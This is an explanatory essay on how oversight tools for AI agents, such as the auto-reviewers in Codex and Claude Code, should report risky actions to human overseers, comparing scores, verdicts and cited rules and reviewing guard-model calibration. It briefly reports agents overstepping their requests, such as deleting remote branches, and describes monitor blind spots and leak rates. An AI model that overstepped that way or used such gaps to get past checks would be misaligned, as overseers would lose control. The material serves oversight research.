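# Scores, verdicts or cited rules: how AI oversight tools should report the risk of an agent's action to people

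## Three ways an oversight tool can report a risky action

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands, editing or deleting files, sending messages and operating other software. Most of these actions are harmless, but a few can do irreversible damage, such as wiping a production database or posting a password in public. The people who deploy agents therefore tend to keep an overseer, a person who can stop them. Agents act far too often for anyone to examine every step carefully, so overseers rely on oversight tools, which are software that assesses an agent's actions and either reports to the overseer or acts on its own assessment. Such a tool typically contains a safety classifier (or guard model), which classifies a given text or action as harmful or not.

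*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) sketches what happens to 10,000 actions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in internal use. Codex took 9,280 of them inside a sandbox, which limits the files and networks it can reach. Each of the remaining 720 would have interrupted a person under manual approval. An automatic reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven.

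When an oversight tool refers a risky action to a person, it can report the risk in three ways, and the choice may affect whether the person stops the right actions. A score is a number for how likely the action is to be harmful. A verdict is a category such as "block" or "high risk". A cited rule is the policy clause that the action breaks, together with the facts that show it. We don't yet know which works best. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have randomly assigned reviewers of agent actions to one of the three, so much of the argument has to rely on theory, tests of the classifiers themselves, and experience from fields that have used warnings for longer, such as medicine.

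### One deletion, three reports

Suppose that a company's server is running out of disk space and an employee tells an agent to free up storage. The agent lists the largest files, finds a database backup that nobody has opened for fourteen months, and proposes to delete it. This may be exactly what the employee wants, since old backups are often junk. The file may also be the last surviving copy of records that the company has since removed from its live database. An oversight tool could report the proposal in any of these forms:

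| Format | What the overseer reads |
|---|---|
| Score | "4% chance of harm" |
| Verdict | "High risk: ask" |
| Cited rule | "Policy 3: never delete the only copy; no other copy found" |

The score shows how risky the tool rates an action, but not why. It is a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 4 in 100 of the actions scored at 4% turn out to be harmful. The overseer still has to decide whether to stop the action, because a 4% chance of harm justifies stopping in some cases but not in others. Somebody has to pick a threshold, the score above which the tool stops an action or sends it to a person.

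With a verdict, somebody has already decided when the tool should ask a person. "High risk: ask" might come from a score of 4% and a threshold of 2%, or from a setting that sends every backup deletion to a person regardless of the circumstances. The overseer cannot tell which, or whether the case was close.

The cited rule is the only one of the three that the overseer can check on the spot, by reading the policy and looking for another copy. But the clause may not apply, for instance because the company exempts backups older than a year. The supporting fact may also be false. If the tool searched only this server, it would report "no other copy found" even if there were a copy in off-site storage. The message also leaves out how likely the harm is.

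Removing the policy clause leaves an evidence display, which shows the file's size, the date someone last opened it and the result of the search for copies, but no judgment from the tool. This fourth option is useful for comparison, because if people decide equally well with the facts alone, the score, verdict or clause adds little.

### Probability and severity

In the table, the same deletion carries a 4% chance of harm and the label "high risk" because the two messages measure different things. The score is the probability that the deletion does harm, while the label also reflects how severe that harm would be. Deleting a folder of image thumbnails could carry the same 4% chance of harm as deleting the only copy of a customer database, but the harm would be less severe because software can regenerate the thumbnails.

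Everyday talk of "risk" blends likelihood and severity, which causes trouble when a tool reports the blend as a number. If the tool labels the deletion "7 out of 10", that might mean a 70% chance of harm, a grave loss if things go wrong, or some mixture of the two by a formula the overseer has never seen. A likely nuisance and an unlikely disaster can both score 7. An overseer can test a 4% probability of harm by collecting the actions with that score and counting how many did harm, but a mixed 7 predicts no particular frequency, so no count could contradict it. The mixed score may still rank actions sensibly, but it can't serve as a probability, and an overseer who multiplied it by the size of the loss would count severity twice.

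Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used a model to grade sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, from 0 to 10 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). A 0 meant a fully reversible action within the local workspace, a 7 meant damage on the level of deleting rows from a production database, and a 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code. The scale measures only severity, so losing the only copy of a company's records would probably score around 7 whether the chance of that loss was 4% or 90%.

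Anthropic also graded the same sessions on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A single number for risk tends to hide this kind of authorization. If the employee had written "delete last year's backup, we have it on tape", the deletion would be just as irreversible, but there would be much less reason to stop it. OpenAI's tools have moved toward reporting risk and authorization separately. According to the code change *Add guardian approval MVP*, the first automatic reviewer in Codex produced a risk score and approved an action only if the score was below 80. By April 2026, according to Vaughan's *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* (2026), the reviewer gave a risk level from low to critical and, in a separate field, a level of user authorization. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* states that the reviewer can approve an action if the risk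 is low, or if the risk is high and the user has authorized it sufficiently.

### What the overseer is trying to do

Overseers do several jobs, and a message that suits one may be of little use in another.

The most familiar job is deciding whether to allow a single action. The agent waits while the employee answers yes or no to a prompt. The decision depends on this particular backup and what would happen if it were lost.

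Ordering a queue is different because it requires comparing actions with each other. A security team might come in to find 200 flagged actions from agents that ran overnight, and have time to review only 30. If 80 of them are labeled "high risk", the team can't tell from the label which to review first.

Auditing happens after the action. When someone notices the backup is gone, an investigator has to reconstruct what information the tool had and why it allowed the action (or, if the agent failed at its task, why the tool stopped it). Vaughan, who writes about Codex for companies with compliance duties, considers the reviewer's written rationale critical for this work, because a log of approvals and denials doesn't give the reasons for them.

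Finally, someone sets policy, deciding in advance which classes of action agents may take. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that organizations using Claude Code write these rules in ordinary prose. A "hard deny" rule blocks an action even if the user asks for it, while a "soft deny" rule allows it if the user has asked for that exact action. "Never delete the only copy of a backup" could be either, depending on how far the company trusts its employees to know what copies exist. Auditing can also show where the policy needs more detail. Anthropic notes that repeated denials for the same destination usually mean that the classifier lacks context, and advises users to add it.

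### What current tools show

The simplest tools just ask a person to approve the action. In Claude Code's manual mode, the example prompt in Anthropic's documentation shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command, the line "This command requires approval" and a choice of answers. The prompt gives no score, risk level or rule. The employee in the backup example would see the delete command and have to work out alone whether another copy exists.

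Prompts like this are common. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Four of the five agents (the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat mode and Codex) relied on frequent prompts at least some of the time. The fifth, ChatGPT's agent mode, offered no permission settings for the remote browser it controls. The researchers' proposals were more varied. Five give users no way to state a policy and instead predict one from the user's request or other context. Six accept plain language, and five offer fixed phone-style options ("always", "once", "never"). Others use security labels or structured rules, and one accepts arbitrary program code.

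Michael and Roesner sort these systems by how users express their wishes and how the software enforces them. Their taxonomy has no category for how a tool reports a risk to the user, perhaps because designers have focused on other things. The survey also shows that a setting can mislead an overseer about whether the tool will report an action at all. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking even though it was set to "Needs approval", and the researchers reproduced this at least three times.

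The main commercial alternative to prompting the person is a classifier that decides for them. Claude Code's auto mode works this way, and Anthropic began making it the default in August 2026, after a test in which it caught more dangerous commands than human reviewers did. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the user's own allow, ask and deny rules come first, with some exceptions. Claude Code then automatically approves most read-only actions and file edits in the working directory. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, which allows or blocks it.

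Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier with two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, the model checks the action again, reasoning step by step. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the second check cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of harmless actions. But on a small set of 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped, it raised the share that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

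The classifier would probably block the backup deletion. The default block list includes irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, and a vague request does not lift the block. "Free up storage" is no more specific than the request in a very similar case from Anthropic, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent set about deleting branches on the remote server. Anthropic argues that the classifier should block this because the user may have meant only the local branches.

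It is less clear that auto mode could supply the facts, the second half of a cited rule. In requests that Claude Code itself sends, the classifier receives the user's messages and most of the agent's commands, but not the commands' results, which Claude Code removes so that hostile text in a file cannot influence the decision. If the agent had searched for other copies and found none, the classifier would not receive that result. For one kind of action, a command that would discard uncommitted work, Claude Code partly remedies this by first checking for such work itself and giving the classifier the result. A rule about only copies would presumably need a similar check.

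After a block in Claude Code, the agent receives the reason and usually tries something safer, while the user gets a notification and can approve the action from a list. Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, pause auto mode and bring back the manual prompts. In September 2026, most sessions showed only "Blocked by classifier" as the reason, although the classifier was scoring each action on an internal severity scale. By late November, most showed the name of the matching rule, such as "Data Exfiltration", but still not the supporting facts or the score.

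Codex gives more explanation, though it goes to the agent first. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a second agent that reviews requests to leave the sandbox and returns a decision with a written rationale. After a denial, the first agent must find a materially safer route or stop and ask the user. Three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews, end the turn. A person can open a list of up to ten recent denials and approve one for a single retry, which the reviewer may refuse again. The rationale in Vaughan's example is close to a cited rule because it includes the name of the system file the command would modify and the fact that the file is outside the workspace. But the rationale is a free-text field, and the reviewer doesn't have to name a clause or a fact.

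AgentTrust, an open-source tool, goes furthest in putting everything into one report. As Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, describes it, the tool checks each action against 170 rules and 42 risk patterns before the action runs, with an optional language model for ambiguous cases. It returns four things together:

- a verdict: allow, warn, block or review, where "warn" still lets the action run and "review" calls for a person or a second policy;
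- a risk level, from none to critical;
- a confidence between 0 and 1;
- an explanation with the identifiers of the rules that fired.

Neither the risk level nor the confidence in the report is a probability of harm, although the report looks like all three formats at once. The risk level again measures severity, as Yang's rubric for labeling the test scenarios shows. The rubric starts with whether anyone can undo the action, and an irreversible action counts as at least "high", which translates into "block". Wider reach and contact with passwords or keys raise the level further. Deleting the only copy of a backup would therefore count as high risk even if the chance that anyone needs it were one in a thousand.

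The confidence value is harder to interpret. On the rule-based path it takes one of four fixed values: 0.97 if the tool detects a dangerous sequence of actions, 0.95 if an action matches both a risk pattern and a rule, 0.80 if it matches only one of them, and 0.60 if it matches nothing. (When the tool fails, the value is 0.3.) Yang chose these constants so that the value rises with the strength of the evidence. A routine directory listing that matches nothing therefore gets an "allow" verdict with a confidence of 0.60. An overseer who read this as the chance of harm would be badly misled. Reading it as the chance that the verdict is right would be almost as misleading, because it would imply that four in ten such approvals are mistakes, while Yang measured 95% accuracy for verdicts across 300 scenarios.

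## What decision theory says each format is worth

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. It usually starts from an ideal decision-maker, in this case an overseer who knows how bad each mistake would be and draws the right conclusion from any evidence. Real overseers aren't ideal, but this case shows how much useful information each format contains. Some of the formats' weaknesses would affect even an ideal overseer.

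### The threshold for stopping an action

Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Allowing the action costs p × M on average, and stopping it costs (1 − p) × F. Stopping is therefore the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

**p > F / (F + M)**

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out the general form of this rule for classifiers and pointed out that the costs need not be money and can be, for example, wasted time. In the backup example, suppose that a needless stop wastes 5 minutes of the employee's time and that, if the agent deletes the only copy of records the company needs, rebuilding them takes 600 minutes. The threshold is then 5/605, or about 0.8%. If rebuilding them took 45 minutes, the threshold would be 5/50, or 10%. The tool's score of 4% lies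 between the two.

| Cost of a wrong deletion | Threshold | Average cost of allowing at 4% | Average cost of stopping at 4% | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 minutes | 0.8% | 24 minutes | 4.8 minutes | Stop |
| 45 minutes | 10% | 1.8 minutes | 4.8 minutes | Allow |

The first overseer should stop the deletion even though it is 96% likely to be harmless. Elkan gives the similar case of a bank refusing a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate. The bank's loss from fraud grows with the size of the payment, so the right threshold differs from one payment to the next. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) states the general rule that each case has its own threshold if the losses from errors vary by case. An agent's mistake might destroy a folder of thumbnails or a customer database, so any single threshold will be wrong for many actions. The threshold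 can also exceed one half. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) works through a case in which a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, which puts the threshold at 80%. An agent repairing a website during an outage might be in that position, if every minute of delay does more harm than the mistake it might make.

F and M must be measured from the same baseline. Elkan found this error in a published dataset on German loans. The dataset counted refusing a good customer as a loss and refusing a bad one as no loss, although the bank has the same amount of cash after either refusal. An overseer could make the same error by forgetting that a justified stop also takes five minutes. Including those minutes barely changes the first threshold but raises the second from 10% to 11%.

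### What a verdict leaves out

A tool that reported "High risk: ask" for every score above 2% would show both overseers the same message. The one who could rebuild the records in 45 minutes could not tell that this deletion's score falls below their own threshold.

In the 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell developed a general way to compare sources of information. As *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) defines it, one signal is more informative than another if the best payoff it allows is at least as high in every decision problem. A score meets this definition relative to any verdict computed from it, because someone who has the score and knows the tool's threshold can work out the verdict. The verdict doesn't reveal the score, since "high risk" might mean 4% or 90%. An ideal overseer can therefore do at least as well with the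 score as with the verdict, whatever the consequences of each choice.

How much a score adds to a label depends on the overseer's threshold for stopping an action. Suppose the tool labels 100 deletions "high risk", of which half have a score of 4% and half a score of 20%. The average is 12%, so an overseer with a 10% threshold who sees only the label should stop all 100, losing 440 minutes to false alarms. With the scores, the same overseer would allow the 4% group and stop the rest, and the total loss would fall to 290 minutes. An overseer with a 0.8% threshold would stop all 100 either way and gain nothing from the scores.

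A verdict can thus be as good as a score if the tool's threshold matches the overseer's. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) argues that if the threshold is fixed, the score only has to be accurate at that point, because above and below it the order of the scores is enough to decide. Calibration across the whole range matters when costs or base rates change, because it lets the user work out a new threshold without retraining the classifier.

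Blackwell's result doesn't cover verdicts that draw on something other than the score. Codex's reviewer, for instance, considers the user's authorization, which a probability of harm leaves out. Blackwell's result doesn't rank scores against cited rules either, because nobody can compute "4%" from "no other copy found" or the reverse. According to *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), when neither signal contains the other, no ranking holds in every context. A security team sorting 200 flagged actions would probably prefer the scores, while an employee who knows the company's storage well might get more from the cited fact.

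The result also assumes an ideal user, and real people sometimes do better with less information. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, asked 150 loan specialists to approve or deny applications and paid them for each correct decision. Wrongly approving a loan cost them the same as wrongly denying one, so the formula gives a threshold of 50%. Specialists who learned only whether the AI's score was above 50% were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the score itself. This is because people who give a score too little or too much weight make some mistakes that an ideal user would avoid. A specialist who distrusts the AI might deny a loan just above the threshold but approve a much safer one. Giving both loans the same label makes the specialist more likely to approve both.

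This is good evidence that a well-chosen verdict can beat a score, but the conditions favored the verdict because the specialists all faced the same costs and had no useful information that the AI lacked. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) reached a different conclusion for fact-checking, where human judgment did add something. The best policy they found automates the cases in which the AI is confident and gives people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's full prediction. However, showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases this way.

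### Why most flags can be false alarms

An overseer who sees only a verdict also has to work out how often such verdicts are right, and intuition is unreliable when harm is rare. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, and a tool flags 90% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 actions, 100 are harmful and the tool flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless actions. Only 90 of the 1,089 flags, about 8%, mark harmful actions.

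Someone who has heard that the tool catches 90% of harmful actions may assume that a flag is 90% likely to be right. This is the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied it to software that looks for attacks on computer systems, and argued that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor. That is true in this example too. Catching every harmful action would raise the share of flags that are right only from 8% to 9%, while cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% of harmless actions would raise it to 47%.

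A flag that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on. Its 8% chance of being right is well above the threshold for the overseer who stands to lose 600 minutes. Stopping all 1,089 flagged actions would waste about 83 hours on false alarms but save 900 hours of reconstruction. For the overseer who stands to lose 45 minutes, the same policy would waste 83 hours to save 68, so without further information they would do better to ignore the flags. These sums count every false alarm equally, but later ones may do more harm because, according to a University of Texas lecture on intrusion detection, frequent false alarms can lead people to disable or ignore the system.

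A calibrated score already takes the base rate into account, so the overseer doesn't have to do this calculation. But the score is calibrated only for the mix of actions the developers used. If half the actions in their test set were harmful, a score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 in that set. In real use, where harmless actions outnumber harmful ones 999 to 1, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%. Elkan proved a formula for this correction. It assumes that the harmful actions in the test set resemble those in real use, that the harmless ones do too, and that only the proportions differ.

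### What the overseer knows and the tool doesn't

One of the main reasons to involve a person is that they may have information the tool lacks. In that case, a bare number causes problems even if it is perfectly calibrated.

Suppose the employee knows there is a copy of the backup on tape. If the tool missed the tape, the real risk is close to zero and the deletion should go ahead. If the tool found the tape and still arrived at 4%, perhaps because old tapes are often unreadable, 4% is the right figure and the employee shouldn't lower it. The tool reports "4% chance of harm" in both cases.

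Counting the same true fact twice can reverse a decision. Suppose deleting backups of this kind normally carries a 20% chance of harm, or odds of 1 to 4, and that going unopened for fourteen months divides the odds by six. A tool that takes the date into account reports odds of 1 to 24, which is 4%. An overseer who then notices the date and makes the same adjustment again gets 1 to 144, or 0.7%. That is just below the 0.8% threshold, so the overseer allows a deletion they should have stopped.

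Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, call this error "correlation neglect". They model the benefit of AI advice as the value of what it adds to the person's own knowledge, minus the loss from combining the two badly. More information never hurts an ideal user, but someone who treats overlapping evidence as independent can make worse decisions with an informative AI than without it. If the overlap is small, advice helps. If it is moderate, advice from a weak AI does harm, and only a sufficiently capable AI makes up for the double counting. If it is large, it is always better to let either the person or the AI decide alone. The paper doesn't estimate the overlap for people who oversee agents. It is probably large when the overseer reads the same command and log as the tool, and small when the overseer knows about things outside the computer,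 such as a tape in a cupboard.

People seem to have trouble with this in practice. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025) asked participants to predict demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm. Participants tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's instead of adjusting only for what the algorithm had missed, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. When the researchers showed participants which factors the algorithm used, error fell by 25%, even though the algorithm remained a black box.

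A cited rule already gives some of this information. "No other copy found" shows that the tool looked for copies and counted their absence against the deletion. An employee who knows about the tape can correct that one fact without guessing what went into a number. An evidence display that included the search result would work as well, since the employee doesn't need the policy clause for this.

Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, developed a theory of tools that pick out a few facts about a case and leave the prediction to the person. They argue for showing facts because people can verify them and combine them with what they already know. In a simulation with data on about 1,500 homes, choosing up to ten facts to suit each home cut the loss from wrong beliefs by more than half compared with showing the same facts every time. Choosing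 facts for each home also beat showing all 43, because some facts mislead a reader who takes them at face value.

But readers may not ask why the tool chose those facts. Guo and Spiess distinguish sophisticated readers, who also learn from what the tool left out, from naive readers, who don't. They show that a selection designed for sophisticated readers can serve naive ones arbitrarily badly. A cited rule can create a simpler version of this problem because it is meant to report the facts that show a breach. The message about the backup mentions the missing copy but not that nobody had opened the file in fourteen months, so a naive overseer would probably overestimate the risk.

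### Calibrated scores that people can't use well

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves that overseers who use a calibrated score sensibly sometimes cannot learn, even with practice, to combine it with their own judgment. Sensible use means that an overseer who would stop an action at one level of concern would also stop it if the tool's score or their own suspicion were higher.

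The invented figures below show how the problem arises. Each cell gives the share of deletions that turn out to be harmful, and all four groups are the same size.

| Tool's score | Overseer is relaxed | Overseer is uneasy |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 7.5% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 10% | 30% |

The score is perfectly calibrated, since each row averages out to the stated figure. The overseer's instincts are also sound overall, since about 15% of the deletions that make them uneasy are harmful, against about 9% of the others. But among deletions scored at 4%, the ones that make the overseer uneasy are less likely to be harmful than the others. Perhaps the overseer worries about files with important-sounding names, and the company keeps tapes of many of those. With a threshold of 0.8%, the best policy at a score of 4% is to stop the deletions that seem fine and allow the ones that seem worrying. No reasonable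 person would do that, so the best sensible policy is to stop both groups, which wastes about two minutes on each deletion that the overseer should have allowed.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the missing property human-alignment. A score has it if the chance of harm never falls when the tool's score and the person's own suspicion both rise. One way to achieve this is to calibrate the score separately for each level of suspicion, so that the uneasy overseer would see 0.5% and the relaxed one 7.5%. Overseers would have to state their own view before seeing the score, which would add a step to every decision. The calibration would also require a record of outcomes for each level of suspicion.

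The 2023 paper tested the theory on existing data from 471 people who judged paintings, sarcasm, incomes and photographs of cities with an AI's help. People with AI advice outperformed the AI alone only in the cities task, where the AI's confidence was best aligned with theirs. But the four tasks differ in many other ways, and the researchers urged caution.

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) reports their follow-up experiment on 703 people. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random would be red or black. They then saw the AI's probability of red and could change their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated in three of the groups, but the researchers varied its alignment by biasing which cards participants saw. People in the better-aligned groups corrected wrong first guesses more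 often, by at least 15 percentage points.

That gap overstates what a better score could achieve, because the groups also saw different cards. In a fourth group, the researchers kept the bias of the worst-aligned group and changed only the score, recalibrating it for different levels of participants' confidence. This improved final guesses by about 2 percentage points. The best result a sensible user could get was also nearly the same in every group, so the limit in the theorem can't explain much of the 15-point gap. More likely, people found the aligned score easier to use.

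Alignment may also make a score easier to learn from. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) showed that with an aligned score, the best policy is a threshold that depends on the person's own confidence. Someone with three levels of confidence must then learn three thresholds. Without alignment, and with 100 possible scores, they might have to learn the right decision for 300 separate combinations. The worst-case loss over T decisions grows at least as fast as √(300 × T) without alignment, but no faster than about √(3 × T × log T) with it. The proof assumes that people find out after every decision whether they were right. Overseers often won't, since a company that keeps its backup may never learn whether deleting it would have mattered.

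### Facts that are cheap to check

The overseer can also investigate before deciding. If an investigation would settle for certain whether the deletion is harmful, it is worth doing as long as it takes less time than the overseer would expect to lose by making the better of the two immediate choices. At a score of 4%, that limit is 4.8 minutes for the overseer who stands to lose 600 minutes and 1.8 minutes for the one who stands to lose 45. With only a score, the overseer doesn't know where to look, and investigating the backup from scratch could easily take half an hour, so neither should investigate. If the report includes "no other copy found", the overseer can go straight to the list of off-site backups, which might take one minute.

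Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve individual decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer. Their main example is a maze. If an AI reports only that a maze has a way out, a person has to solve the maze to check, but if the AI also draws the path, the person can follow it in seconds. Highlighting the words that led an AI to call a film review positive is much less useful, because the highlights can seem plausible even when the answer is wrong.

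Fok and Weld support the argument with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. In all five where the explanation allowed verification, people and AI together outperformed either alone. The same happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, it also happened when people saw just the AI's recommendation and confidence, without an explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable after the results had been published.

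On their account, an explanation doesn't have to reflect how the AI reached its answer. If a classifier flagged the deletion because of the file's name but cited the missing copy as its reason, an overseer could still check for a copy and decide correctly. But the explanation would mislead an auditor trying to find out why the tool flags so many deletions.

Verification also tends to work better in one direction. A drawn path proves that a maze has a way out, but a faulty path doesn't prove that it has none. In the backup case, the tool's objection is easy to refute and hard to confirm. One readable tape disproves "no other copy found", but an overseer who finds nothing may have looked in the wrong place. Even if there is no other copy, the overseer has confirmed only that the deletion breaks the rule, and can still only estimate the probability that anyone will ever need those records.

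## Measurements of whether safety classifiers' scores can be believed

An overseer can compare a score with their own threshold only if the score is calibrated. Researchers have checked this for many safety classifiers by comparing their scores with labeled examples. Most of these checks cover classifiers that screen text, such as requests for dangerous instructions, because there is much less data on agents' actions.

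### How a classifier produces a score

Most guard models are language models that answer with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". Before choosing the word, the model computes a number, called a logit, for each word that could come next. To get a score, software raises *e* to the power of each label's logit and divides the result for "unsafe" by the sum of both results. If the logit for "unsafe" is 3.18 below that for "safe", the score is 4%. That difference, −3.18, is the natural logarithm of the odds of harm (4 to 96), called the log-odds.

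A developer can also ask the model to write a number between 0 and 100. This works even for commercial models that don't provide logits.

Another method is to run the classifier several times with some randomness and use the share of "unsafe" answers as the score. One "unsafe" answer in 25 runs would give a score of 4%. But a classifier can give the same wrong answer every time. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) tested a guard model that writes out its reasoning before each verdict, and found that two runs on the same text disagreed only 2.5% of the time. The guard's verdicts were wrong much more often than that, so a score based on agreement would have made most of its mistakes look certain.

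### Calibration and ranking

To measure calibration, researchers sort cases into groups by score and compare the average score in each group with the share of cases that were really harmful. A plot of one against the other is called a reliability diagram, and a perfectly calibrated classifier would put every point on the diagonal. The expected calibration error reduces the diagram to one number by averaging the gaps, with larger groups counting for more. Here is an invented example with 1,000 actions:

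| Scores in the group | Actions | Average score | Share really harmful | Gap | Gap × share of all actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 800 | 2% | 3% | 1 point | 0.8 |
| 10–50% | 100 | 30% | 20% | 10 points | 1.0 |
| 50–100% | 100 | 90% | 60% | 30 points | 3.0 |

The calibration error is 0.8 + 1.0 + 3.0, or only 4.8%, even though this tool's high scores overstate the risk by 30 points. The gap in the lowest group adds less than a point to the total, but it is larger than the 0.8% threshold from the backup example. A low average error therefore doesn't guarantee that the scores are accurate enough near a particular threshold.

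The Brier score avoids grouping. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where harm counts as 1 and no harm as 0, so lower is better. A score of 4% gives a squared difference of 0.0016 if the action was harmless and 0.92 if it was harmful. Log loss, a related measure, penalizes confident mistakes even more heavily.

A well-calibrated score can still be useless. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a predictor is perfectly calibrated if it always reports the base rate. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, a tool that scored every action 0.1% would have no calibration error, but nobody could use it to decide which actions to stop.

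Such a tool lacks ranking, the ability to give harmful actions higher scores than harmless ones. A common measure of ranking is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful action has a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Halving every score would ruin the calibration but leave the ranking unchanged. A security team choosing 30 of 200 flagged actions to review needs only a good ranking, while an overseer who compares a score with a threshold of 0.8% also needs good calibration.

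### Guard models that screen text

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports the first broad test, which covered nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. The test measured calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence in its verdicts and how often they were right. A 4% chance of harm counted as 96% confidence in "safe". The lowest average error was 14.4% for users' prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for AI responses (MD-Judge). Several models made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence.

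WildGuard also showed that a classifier can be accurate but poorly calibrated. On prompts written to get around safety rules, it had an F1 of 92.8% and a calibration error of 34.9%. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of harmful cases the model catches. An F1 that high implies an accuracy of at least 87%, so overconfidence can explain less than half of the calibration error. In many cases, WildGuard's verdict must have been right but its confidence score much too low.

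The error also depended on which language model wrote the response, which should have been irrelevant. WildGuard's calibration error was 9.2% for one model's responses and 37.3% for another's. In a separate check, Liu and colleagues replaced AI responses with a blank space, which can't be harmful. Llama Guard 3 gave the blank an average 63% chance of being safe after a safe prompt, but only 16% after an unsafe one. A tool with the same weakness might give a harmless command a high risk score because of alarming words elsewhere in the agent's log.

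Newer models do somewhat better. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) built LLaDA-Guard, which compares how well a text fits the label "unsafe" with how well it fits "safe". Its average calibration error was 8.75%, against 13.84% for Qwen3Guard, a strong conventional guard model. But Qwen3Guard ranked unsafe texts slightly better, so a developer who chose between them by ranking would have got the less well-calibrated probabilities.

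Lek and colleagues also looked at how scores change as a guard model reads more of a prompt. The scores of conventional guards often jumped from low to near certainty as soon as a suspicious phrase such as "credit card details" appeared, even if the rest of the prompt made it harmless. This may explain part of their overconfidence.

### Reasoning and written confidence

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning's Razor* that having a safety classifier reason before answering improves its verdicts but can make its scores less useful. They raised each classifier's threshold until it flagged at most 1% of harmless texts, then measured what share of harmful texts it still caught. A Llama model trained as a safety classifier caught 40.0% without reasoning and 13.8% with it, although reasoning made it more accurate overall.

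Written reasoning tends to push a classifier's scores toward 0 or 100%, even when the verdict is wrong. In one example, the score of a harmless text rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. Suppose 2% of harmless texts score 99.9%. Keeping false alarms below 1% then requires a threshold at least that high, so the classifier misses every harmful text that scores lower.

Chegini and colleagues also compared scores from label probabilities with confidence that the model wrote as a number. For QwQ-32B, a model built for reasoning, these were the average shares of harmful texts caught at a 1% false alarm rate:

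| Source of the score | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Label probabilities | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Written number | 10.0% | 15.5% |

On several datasets, the written scores caught no harmful texts. The two methods usually rank texts similarly, but models tend to write the same few numbers, so a threshold can't be set precisely. For example, if 5% of harmless texts receive a written score of 95 and no text receives a higher one, any threshold will flag either all of those texts or none of them.

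Rounded scores are a particular problem when harm is rare. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), which tested a model that extracts probabilities from police crash reports, proves a limit on calibration for any model whose probabilities come from a fixed list. For example, suppose a model outputs only whole percentages and 0.1% of actions are harmful. If it gave every action at least 1%, its average score would be at least ten times too high. To be calibrated, it would have to give exactly 0% to at least 90% of actions, and none of those could be harmful.

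Tests of more recent models on other tasks also give reasons to distrust written confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) put 200 questions to 15 leading models. Two had better Brier scores than the human tester, but several did worse than a calibrated random guesser, and the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six leading models to work out an author's age, and for five of them, answers with higher stated confidence were no more likely to be right. However, *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of their own accuracy inside models, which their written confidence barely reflected. Reading that signal requires access to a model's internal activations, which companies that buy a commercial model usually don't have.

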